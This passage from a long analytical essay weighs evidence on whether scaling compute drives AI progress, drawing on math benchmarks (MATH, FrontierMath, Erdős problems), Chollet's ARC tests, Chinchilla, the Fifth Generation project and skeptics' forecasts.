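| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The PaLM column supports what Hendrycks and colleagues said about size. Making PaLM more than 60 times larger added about seven points, and at that rate it would need more than 10^19 parameters to reach 40 percent. Their trend line, extended to 540 billion parameters, predicts about 10 percent, close to what PaLM scored. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, so training on the right text raised the score more than a sixtyfold increase in size did. But size helped much more once a model had been trained on that text.

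Minerva is therefore poor evidence that larger models alone would have been enough. It is better evidence for scaling in the loose sense, because more text and more attempts per problem both apply more data or computation to much the same method. Nobody wrote rules of algebra into the program or designed a new kind of network. Writing out the steps may have been the newest part of the method, but the table does not isolate its effect. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues found that models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering.

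So they were right about what would not work, but they wrongly suggested that a solution was far off. The forecasters made a similar mistake. They had not expected a score above 50 percent until 2025, as Wu (2022), one of the program's makers, pointed out in the forum post *Minerva*.

Lewkowycz and colleagues checked whether Minerva had simply memorized answers. They took the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter version answered correctly and most consistently across repeated attempts, searched for them in the mathematical web pages in its training data, and found none. They also reworded 20 problems or changed their numbers, and accuracy did not clearly fall. About 8 percent of the model's correct answers came from faulty reasoning, rising to 30 percent on the hardest problems.

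Almost all of the gain from voting came from the first 64 attempts. When the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts was right, the 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva scored 84.5 percent, or at least 68 percent after they allowed for answers that were right by luck. Minerva often produced a correct solution that voting did not select. This is a general limit on **test-time compute**, the computing a trained system uses while it answers, because extra attempts are most useful when there is a way to tell the good ones from the bad.

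### From contest problems to unsolved ones

As models improved on MATH, researchers wrote harder tests. When the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of problems meant to approach research level, the models of the time solved less than 2 percent of them. Epoch AI writes on its *FrontierMath* page on open problems that high-school mathematics still challenged AI systems in mid-2024, but that by the end of 2025 they were solving problems meant only for top experts.

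Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, appeared in July 2025, when the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent. The two tests were slightly different, because Epoch had released a corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections are far too small to explain the rise, but the scores alone do not show how much of it came from larger training runs, better training methods or longer thinking.

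Epoch's next test used problems that nobody had solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) selected 68 conjectures from 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A program has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This solves the problem of recognizing a correct answer, but it can make proofs much longer. One 18-page proof of an earlier Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

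Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models, each with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two problems and the others solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and different software, and it solved three more, bringing its total to 5 of 68. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

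Ten times the money therefore bought three more solutions, which looks like steeply diminishing returns overall. The larger budget helped with a few problems that Astra could not solve within the $300 limit, but repeated attempts did little for the rest. Astra solved one of the original two problems in all six attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271, and the other in all four. Each successful attempt at the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384, so the $300 limit would have cut off all of them. The 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed.

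Some of the rest were soon solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page counts 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. OpenAI used an unreleased model, and Epoch complains that AI companies disclose little about how they obtain such results. Outsiders cannot tell whether the new solutions came from a better model or from much higher spending.

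### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The ARC tests began with an argument against judging AI by its skill at particular tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a Google engineer, argued that developers with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can make a system as skilled as they like, which hides how well it copes with anything new. He proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two programs play a new game equally well, but one needed ten practice games and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent by his definition.

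Chollet's 2019 measure takes account of how much a system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, how hard it was to get from that experience to the new task, and how wide a range of tasks it can learn. It does not count computation, though Chollet discusses computing, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency one might want to measure. A program that learned from three examples after a year of calculation could therefore score well.

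*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposed definition, praises it but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning.

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later called ARC-AGI-1, to test this ability. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented task in the same style, where G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is an empty cell.

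```
Example 1            Example 2            New grid
. . . . .            . . . . .            . . . . . . . . . .
. G G G .            . G G G .            . G G G G . G G G .
. G . G .            . G . . .            . G . . G . G . . .
. G G G .            . G G G .            . G G G G . G G G .
. . . . .            . . . . .            . . . . . . . . . .
```

becomes              becomes              becomes?
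. . . . .            . . . . .
. G G G .            . G G G .
. G Y G .            . G . . .
. G G G .            . G G G .
. . . . .            . . . . .
```

In the first example, a yellow cell appears inside a closed green shape. In the second, the shape has a gap and nothing changes. Most people will conclude that yellow fills enclosed spaces, so in the new grid they will fill both empty cells inside the left-hand shape and leave the right-hand shape unchanged. The task requires ideas such as "inside" and "closed" but no schooling. Because each task has its own rule, memorizing the answers to other tasks should not help much.

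### Searching for the rule

For years, the programs that did best on this test used something close to brute force in the narrow sense. A programmer supplies a set of operations on grids, such as rotating a shape, finding enclosed cells or changing a color, and the computer tries combinations until one reproduces all the examples. With 100 operations there are 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step ones. The task above needs only two steps, "find the enclosed cells" and "color them yellow".

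The computer can test each candidate against the examples, but a wrong candidate can pass. The rule "color the center of the grid yellow if the cell to its right is green" also fits both examples, but it fails on the new grid. The method also depends on built-in knowledge, because a person has to choose useful operations.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) notes that "basic brute enumeration" had scored up to 50 percent on ARC-AGI years earlier. (Chollet co-founded ARC Prize to run the tests.) GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 percent four years later. Chollet was right that larger language models alone would not do well on his test, but brute-force search, which the test was designed to resist, did better than they did.

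In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt combined the two. According to ARC Prize, he had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each task and checked them automatically. He scored 43 percent, compared with 5 percent when GPT-4o answered directly. GPT-4o's plausible guesses replaced the list of hand-written operations, so the search could skip most of the possible programs.

The arithmetic of repeated attempts explains both the power of this method and its cost. If each program has a probability *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *k* programs is right is

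1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct, at least one of 2,048 programs will be correct about 87 percent of the time. If the chance is one in 100,000, that falls to 2 percent. Each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve tasks on which each attempt is roughly a tenth as likely to succeed. If a test has about as many tasks at each level of difficulty, the score rises by a constant amount each time compute is multiplied by ten. ARC Prize expected this logarithmic pattern wherever something outside the model can recognize a correct answer.

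Using the attempts more cleverly also helped. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes a program that took the best early attempts and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to improve them. The program scored 53.6 percent.

### o3 and the $4,560 puzzle

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the model at two levels of compute on 100 unpublished tasks.

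| Samples per task | Score | Estimated cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

The costs are uncertain because OpenAI had not set a price for the model. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives ARC Prize's original figure of $6,677 for running the cheaper setting on a separate set of 400 public tasks, or about $17 each. ARC Prize later revised its estimates, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reports a far higher estimate for the expensive setting. It also quotes Toby Ord's calculation that o3 wrote about 43 million words per task in that setting, nearly as many as the Encyclopaedia Britannica contains.

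The expensive setting used about 172 times as much compute and scored 11.8 points higher. As with the scaling laws for language models, one can describe this as a small gain for so much extra compute or point out that it cut failures almost in half. People were much cheaper, at about $5 a task.

Chollet, who had more reason than most to dismiss the result as brute force, wrote in ARC Prize's report that the scores "aren't just the result of applying brute force compute" and called o3 a genuine breakthrough. He thought earlier language models stored a huge number of small programs and could only retrieve them, while o3 could combine them into a new one for each task. He suspected it did this by searching through possible chains of reasoning, perhaps a little like the way AlphaZero searches through moves.

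Chollet also wrote that "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." This is convincing if he meant training a larger GPT-4, since years of larger models had brought scores to only 5 percent. The claim is less convincing for test-time compute, because Greenblatt had raised GPT-4o's score from 5 to 43 percent mainly by sampling. The low-compute setting is better evidence for Chollet's view, because o3 scored far higher with six samples per task than Greenblatt had with 2,048 programs. However, OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice tasks, and Chollet admitted that he could only speculate about how it worked. He therefore did not have enough evidence to claim that the result "proves that architecture is everything".

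Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction in people and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, questioned whether o3 had found the simple rules that people see in these puzzles, and whether solving them with so much computation defeated the purpose of the test. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich called the result "a very impressive leap in performance" in *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, but was cautious because so little was known about how OpenAI's models worked.

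Mitchell's doubt is hard to dismiss on the score alone, because the test checks only the final grid. A program can pass with a rule that happens to work once, like the one about the center cell. Even at the expensive setting, o3 failed about 9 percent of the public tasks, including some that people find easy. *PotARCin* (2026) was still investigating whether models with near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-1 have learned each rule well enough to reuse it on closely related problems.

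The objection about cost did not last as long. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 a task. That is nearly 9,000 times cheaper than the expensive o3 run, and about a tenth of what ARC Prize had paid people.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize had been working on a harder version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, since 2022. When it reported o3's results, it predicted that the new version might hold the model below 30 percent even with a great deal of computing. ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025, and the first scores were around 3 percent. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in that year's competition, which strictly limited computing, scored 24 percent at $0.20 a task. By September 2026 the leading models had reached 95.0 percent.

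ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games. Players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 percent.

The scoring rule penalizes trial and error. For each level, the score is

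(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 moves and the program needs 100, the program gets 1 percent instead of 10. Thinking is free, because the formula counts only actions that change the game. This is closer to Chollet's original definition than a price per task, since the number of moves measures how much experience a player needed.

Scores depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can remember. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game using a harness people had designed for it, and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. Built-in knowledge has long had this weakness, and ARC Prize kept such harnesses off its official leaderboard.

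Other features of a harness are harder to classify. According to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, up from 0.43 percent for a model released three months earlier. OpenAI replied in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness had held its model back by throwing away the model's reasoning after every move and cutting off old material instead of summarizing it. OpenAI reported a score of 38.3 percent with both settings changed. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such settings as fair if a company offers them to all its customers and did not develop them for the test. That seems right, since a person who forgot her plan after each move would also do badly.

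ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, lists Astra's score as 62.7 percent with the standard harness, where the model can keep only the notes it writes, and 99.9 percent with one that preserves its reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, about $26,000 | 98.6%, about $17,000 |
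| High | 54.8%, about $41,000 | 99.9%, about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5%, about $38,000 | 98.0%, about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2%, about $50,000 | 96.7%, about $23,000 |

These figures are difficult to explain as brute force at test time, because remembering earlier work helped more than additional computing did. The best results were also among the cheapest. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the second harness than with maximum effort in the first. When both harnesses solved a game at the same setting, the second used about half as many tokens.

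At maximum effort in the second harness, Astra also used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. According to The Decoder, scoring at launch used a stricter comparison, the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize admits that it had expected people to keep their advantage in number of moves.

Astra clearly learned these games quickly, but the results don't measure what went into its training, so they don't show how efficiently it gained that ability. Chollet warned in 2019 that unlimited experience before a test can produce skill in it, and counting moves during a game doesn't show how much related practice a model had beforehand.

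### Moving the standard

Each of Chollet's tests has been replaced by a harder one after programs started to pass it. Critics of AI skeptics have long complained about this practice. In his 2019 paper, Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who observed that whenever a computer did something new, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking.'"

Chollet replied that the complaint confuses a skill with the ability to acquire it. A person who plays chess well must have learned how, and could presumably have learned other things, whereas a chess program may owe its skill entirely to the people who built it. On this view, changing the test is like giving students new exam questions after the old ones leaked.

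ARC Prize also announced much of its position in advance. It was developing ARC-AGI-2 before o3 existed. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system had artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. In 2024 Chollet gave a rule for when to stop making new tests, writing that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

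However, a low first score is unsurprising if designers look for tasks that current models fail. It proves that a gap exists but is weak evidence of its size, and how quickly models closed each gap suggests that it was often narrower than it looked. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the series may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet's stopping rule is also a problem, because nobody can show that a task is impossible to invent.

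ARC Prize does seem to have moved the standard in one way. After o3's result, it began requiring every report to cover efficiency, including the cost of computing, although the 2019 definition had left computing out. There were sensible reasons for this. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and ARC Prize's public leaderboard already had a spending limit. But a critic who switches from "it cannot learn new things" to "it learns them too expensively" has given up the first claim and should say so, as Chollet did when he called o3 a breakthrough.

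Redesigning a test is sound measurement if the old results still count, but it becomes a moving standard when someone uses each new test to argue that passing the last one meant nothing. Mathematicians went from MATH to FrontierMath to unsolved problems, and few people regard that as cheating, because nobody claims the earlier successes were worthless.

### Verdicts on the four claims

The plateau claim was right about larger models on their own. PaLM stayed below 10 percent on MATH, and the models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o gained only five points on ARC-AGI-1. But the claim was wrong about how long the tests would last, because researchers also found ways to use computing to train models on better material and to let them think longer when answering. These methods have limits too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that performance typically levels off as a model thinks for longer. Critics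 have usually been right to predict that a particular method will stop improving, but progress on the task has usually continued despite predictions that it would stop.

The generality claim is now much weaker on these tests. GPT-6 Astra did well on both expert mathematics and unfamiliar games, and no one has reported that it used hand-written knowledge of either. The claim remains true of specially built harnesses and of searches through hand-chosen operations. It may also hold outside tests of this kind, since a computer can check the answers to all of them. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

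The evidence on the insight claim is mixed, partly because of secrecy. The Minerva paper gave enough detail for others to see what each ingredient contributed, and it showed that a model can often find a correct solution that it cannot recognize as correct. OpenAI published much less about o3, so even its admirers had to guess why it worked. ARC Prize did see Astra invent a compact notation while playing, which it used to record the objects in a game, their rules and its own plans. This is closer to the understanding that critics had asked for than to a blind search through moves.

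The cost claim was correct about o3, whose best score cost hundreds of times what a person charged, but it was out of date within about two years. It still has some force at the frontier. Epoch's whole bill, divided among the five Erdős problems that Astra solved, comes to about $44,000 per solution, nearly all of it spent on failed attempts. Whether that is too much depends on what a solution is worth. Thomas Bloom chose only problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a leading journal, and $44,000 would pay a mathematician's salary for only a short time.

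## Where more computing disappointed, and forecasts that it soon would

The cases so far are mostly famous successes, which would make any method look good. More computing has also disappointed the people who paid for it. A Japanese government project built the fast machines it had planned in the 1980s, but computer makers didn't want them. In 2022 a language model beat another four times its size. In 2025 two of the largest models any company had announced fell short of expectations. Critics have used such disappointments to forecast that scaling would soon stop producing worthwhile gains.

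### The Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. The ministry and the country's computer manufacturers set up an institute called ICOT to run it. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, relays an account of the plans by Koichi Furukawa, a professor at Keio University. The planners wanted a prototype with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, compared with about 100,000 for a workstation of the time.

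An inference here is one step in a logic program. The programmer writes facts, such as "Aiko is a parent of Ken" and "Ken is a parent of Yumi", and rules, such as "a parent of a parent is a grandparent". If someone asks for Yumi's grandparents, the computer searches for facts that satisfy the rule and finds Aiko. ICOT began with Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, and later designed its own, KL1, so that many processors could share a search.

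*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. ICOT got roughly the speed it had planned. Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues, who evaluated the project, put the speed at 150 million inferences a second. ICOT reports that its largest machines had 512 and 256 processors, and that a theorem-proving program ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one. The program had to divide the work among processors as it ran, because nobody can tell in advance which branches of a proof will be long. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) adds that the program proved some open problems in algebra.

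The project did much worse in the market. Feigenbaum's group found that ICOT's applications never got beyond demonstrations and that the manufacturers became disenchanted. A committee set up by MITI praised the research but thought companies could not turn it into products within a few years. In June 1992 the New York Times described the project as "fizzling to a close", in an article that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The article quoted the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, on the criticism he faced "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

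Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, object that the project was meant as basic research for the international community and never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. This is a reasonable answer to the commercial complaint, but it doesn't explain why such fast reasoning machines did so little useful reasoning.

Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, writes that foreign researchers tended to call the vision a great success and the lack of commercially competitive machines the main failure. ICOT's figures support the criticism of the machines. Spread over 256 or 512 processors, 150 million inferences a second is only 0.3 to 0.6 million per processor. After the main project ended, researchers rewrote KL1 for ordinary computers, and Uchida reports 3.7 million inferences a second on a workstation from the American company DEC. Furukawa had forecast about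 2 million per processor for ICOT's type of machine by 2000. The workstation has an advantage in this comparison because a single processor doesn't have to coordinate with others, but the gap is large.

The hardware explains why nobody bought the machines. It explains the lack of applications less convincingly, because logic programs also needed people to write down what they knew. Helic-II, one of ICOT's best programs, predicted possible judgments in criminal cases from the penal code and earlier cases. To extend it, the researchers needed more rules, more cases and more help from lawyers, none of which faster machines could supply. Uchida admitted that the ultimate goal was "still very far away". Faster machines did not help much with long searches either. If every further step in a proof multiplies the possibilities by ten, a machine 220 times faster gets only about two steps further in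 the same time.

The project's failure counts more heavily against hand-coded logic than against using more computing. Critics of brute force can fairly say that the project had plenty of processors and the wrong method, but that method was built-in knowledge, which many of those critics wanted more of. Management made things worse. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Warren blames a fixed ten-year schedule of phases, milestones and machines that left ICOT little room to change direction.

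### How Chinchilla beat a model four times its size

By 2022 companies were building larger language models but training most of them on about the same amount of text. They were following Kaplan's scaling law, under which most extra compute should go toward making the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer was supposed to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

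Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind checked this recipe by training more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. They tested this by training Chinchilla with as much compute as DeepMind had used for Gopher, a much larger model.

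| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Training takes roughly six floating-point operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. In one set of experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the compute and varied the model size. The loss fell as the models got larger, then rose again because the largest ones could not train on enough text before the compute ran out. The best size was the one with the lowest loss, and they repeated the procedure for nine compute budgets.

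They also fitted a formula to all their results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the unavoidable part of the loss. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. With the published constants, replacing Gopher with Chinchilla adds about 0.03 to the second term but takes about 0.09 off the third, so the predicted loss falls from 1.99 to 1.94. Researchers at Epoch AI later found problems with this fit, but Chinchilla still has the lower predicted loss with their corrected constants.

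The prediction held. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6 percent right and Gopher 60.0. Forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023, more than a year later, to reach only 63.4 percent. Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on 58 of 62 tasks in another collection, though it did worse on college mathematics and formal logic. The comparison was imperfect because DeepMind had also slightly changed the training procedure and the mix of text, and it had only two runs of this size, but the hundreds of smaller runs support the same conclusion.

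Kaplan's group had gone wrong partly because of how it scheduled and measured its training runs. Training adjusts a network's parameters by large amounts at first and smaller amounts toward the end. The group used one schedule of adjustments for every run and took some of its measurements partway through, before the final small adjustments. This made a model's loss look worse than it would after a complete run of that length. Hoffmann and colleagues think this helped produce the mistaken advice to put size first. Many of the models in the earlier study were also very small.

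The Chinchilla paper refuted one way of scaling, adding parameters without adding training text. Megatron-Turing NLG had more than seven times as many parameters as Chinchilla but scored lower on nearly every test they shared. The paper still supports scaling itself, because its formula predicts a lower loss with more compute as long as the developer divides it well between parameters and text. A model of Gopher's size would have been the right choice for someone with about 17 times Gopher's compute and 5.9 trillion tokens of text. The paper recommended collecting much more text.

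Still, the critics have a point here. Several companies had spent large sums on oversized models because they trusted a recipe that nobody had checked carefully enough, and they learned more from a study of small models than they would have from another giant one. Developers have since moved away from Chinchilla's ratio in the other direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterward. A company that expects many users may train a small model on far more text to make each answer cheaper.

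### GPT-4.5 and Behemoth

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model so far. It answered more factual questions correctly than GPT-4o, the company's standard model, and made up fewer answers. OpenAI's own figures also show that it solved 36.7 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition for high-school students, up from 9.3 percent for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a far cheaper OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, solved 87.3 percent. OpenAI charged software developers 30 times as much to send text to GPT-4.5 as to GPT-4o, and stopped offering them GPT-4.5 in July.

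Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned on the day of the release that GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model and would not "crush benchmarks". OpenAI presented larger text predictors and reasoning as separate ways to improve, and said the first would give the second a better starting point. This is a fair explanation of the scores, and a fourfold improvement in mathematics is hardly a plateau. But it also implies that size alone had become a more expensive way to get these results than reasoning.

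Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is a clearer disappointment but weaker evidence. Meta announced the model, which had nearly two trillion parameters, in April 2025 while still training it, and claimed it already beat GPT-4.5 on several math and science tests. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta never released Behemoth, and in 2026 it replaced the Llama 4 family with a new model, Muse Spark. Meta explained little publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether the problem was Behemoth's size, its training text or ordinary engineering mistakes.

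### Four forecasts

The best-known prediction that scaling would falter is Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus on March 10, 2022. "We may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning," he wrote, "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns." He named toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense as measures on which larger models had begun to falter. He also argued that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and recommended combining neural networks with programs that apply explicit rules to symbols.

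The essay sets no deadline, and "may" and "perhaps" make it hard to refute. But "already" is a claim about 2022 that can be checked against the measures he named. Hoffmann and colleagues published their results later that month. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6 percent and Gopher 29.5, although Chinchilla was only trained better, not designed to be more truthful. The two were about equal on toxicity, as Marcus would have expected. Minerva's jump in mathematics followed in June and ChatGPT in November. The essay was mostly wrong about language models in 2022.

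In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. That is part of its argument, and nobody has refuted it, but it is a much safer claim than the essay's other one, that researchers may already have reached limits.

Marcus had good reason to distrust confident predictions from the other side. His essay opens with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 no radiologist had lost a job to a neural network.

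In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician David Donoho (2023) described the success of large models as a speculative bet that had paid off by luck. "For the next decade," he wrote, "the brute force approach is unlikely to pay off as it did recently." He argued mainly that training costs "simply can't scale by another 100 or thousand", because each large increase brings a small improvement and societies have other uses for their wealth and energy. He expected shared data, shared code and open competitions to drive progress instead.

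Donoho's decade runs until October 2033, so it is too early for a final verdict. In the first three years, the returns have held up better than he expected. His argument about costs is still unsettled, though investors have been more willing to pay than he thought. He put training budgets in 2023 at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and perhaps soon billions. An economist writing for Econlib in early 2026 noted that private investment in AI in the United States could exceed $100 billion a year. That figure covers much more than training, but it shows how much money companies can now raise. Donoho is plainly right that no cost can keep growing a hundredfold every decade in the long run, but we can't tell from this when the growth will end.

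The press reports of November 2024 described slowing gains from pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, then called Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters and Bloomberg published similar accounts about several companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied in a post that "there is no wall". Orion was released three months later as GPT-4.5, and its reception suggests that the reporters' sources had described it accurately. Some readers concluded from the reports that AI in general was slowing down, which the evidence did not support.

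Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done much to promote scaling, told Reuters in 2024 that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that a new age of discovery had begun. He changed the dates in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, calling 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. Now, he said, it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. Sutskever was by then running a company with much less computing than its largest rivals, so he had an interest in making this claim. He also gave no deadline or measure for testing it, and his mention of big computers leaves plenty of room for further scaling.

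### The record since 2024

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one scale, so researchers can compare models that were never given the same tests. Its points are an arbitrary unit, but a change in how fast scores rise is still meaningful.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
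| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch finds that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. From GPT-5 to Astra, it rose about 16 points a year. Anyone who expected AI in general to slow down in these years was wrong, at least as far as tests can measure. But the index doesn't record what the models cost, and companies try hard to do well on tests like those it includes.

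Larger training runs do not fully explain the faster progress. OpenAI has not published the compute it used for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but Epoch estimates that GPT-5, the better model, probably used less. Its explanation is that OpenAI could gain more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another large round of pre-training. Epoch expected later models to use more compute again.

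In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model practices on problems whose answers a computer can check. Suppose it tries a mathematics problem 16 times and gets it right four times. Training adjusts its parameters to make the reasoning in those four attempts more likely. After many thousands of problems, the model has learned to divide a task into steps, notice mistakes and try another approach. It also learns to write much longer chains of reasoning, which raises its test-time compute. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are early examples of models trained this way.

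Both sides claim this change as a victory. Skeptics say they foresaw diminishing returns from larger text predictors, and companies did turn to another method soon after the first signs of trouble. Their opponents reply that the new method is also general and improves with more compute. A model that tries many solutions and learns from the successful ones has more in common with AlphaGo Zero than with a logic program from ICOT.

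The disagreement is largely about what "scaling" means. The skeptics of 2024 were roughly right about pre-training ever larger models, but scaling continued in the broader sense of finding general methods that can use more compute. Still, defenders of scaling should not get credit for every new method that needs a lot of computing. Researchers had to figure out how to make reinforcement learning work on language models, and a company that had only built a larger GPT-4.5 would have fallen behind.

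The Econlib essay agrees that scaling works but argues that limits on energy and data will make better methods necessary. One reader replied that calling for better general learning methods is no objection to Sutton, since he calls for them too.

### What would prove today's skeptics right

Toby Ord has made the most testable forecast of the current skeptics. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute, he said he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently because a model may write thousands of words of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right, whereas in pre-training it gets feedback on every token. Companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly at first because they started from very little, but they cannot keep multiplying it once it takes up much of their computing.

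Ord doesn't say how much slowing would count as appreciable. A return to about 8 points a year on Epoch's index in 2027 and 2028, while companies kept increasing their spending, would be good evidence for his forecast. Another two years at 15 points a year would count against it, unless the improvement came mainly from methods that needed little extra compute.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French outlet Alliancy in September 2026. He thinks machines need to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, so that they can predict the results of their actions. His view would gain strong support if a different kind of system learned ordinary household work from modest experience while language models kept failing at it. High scores in mathematics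 do not refute him, because he never said that language models would do badly on text-based tests.

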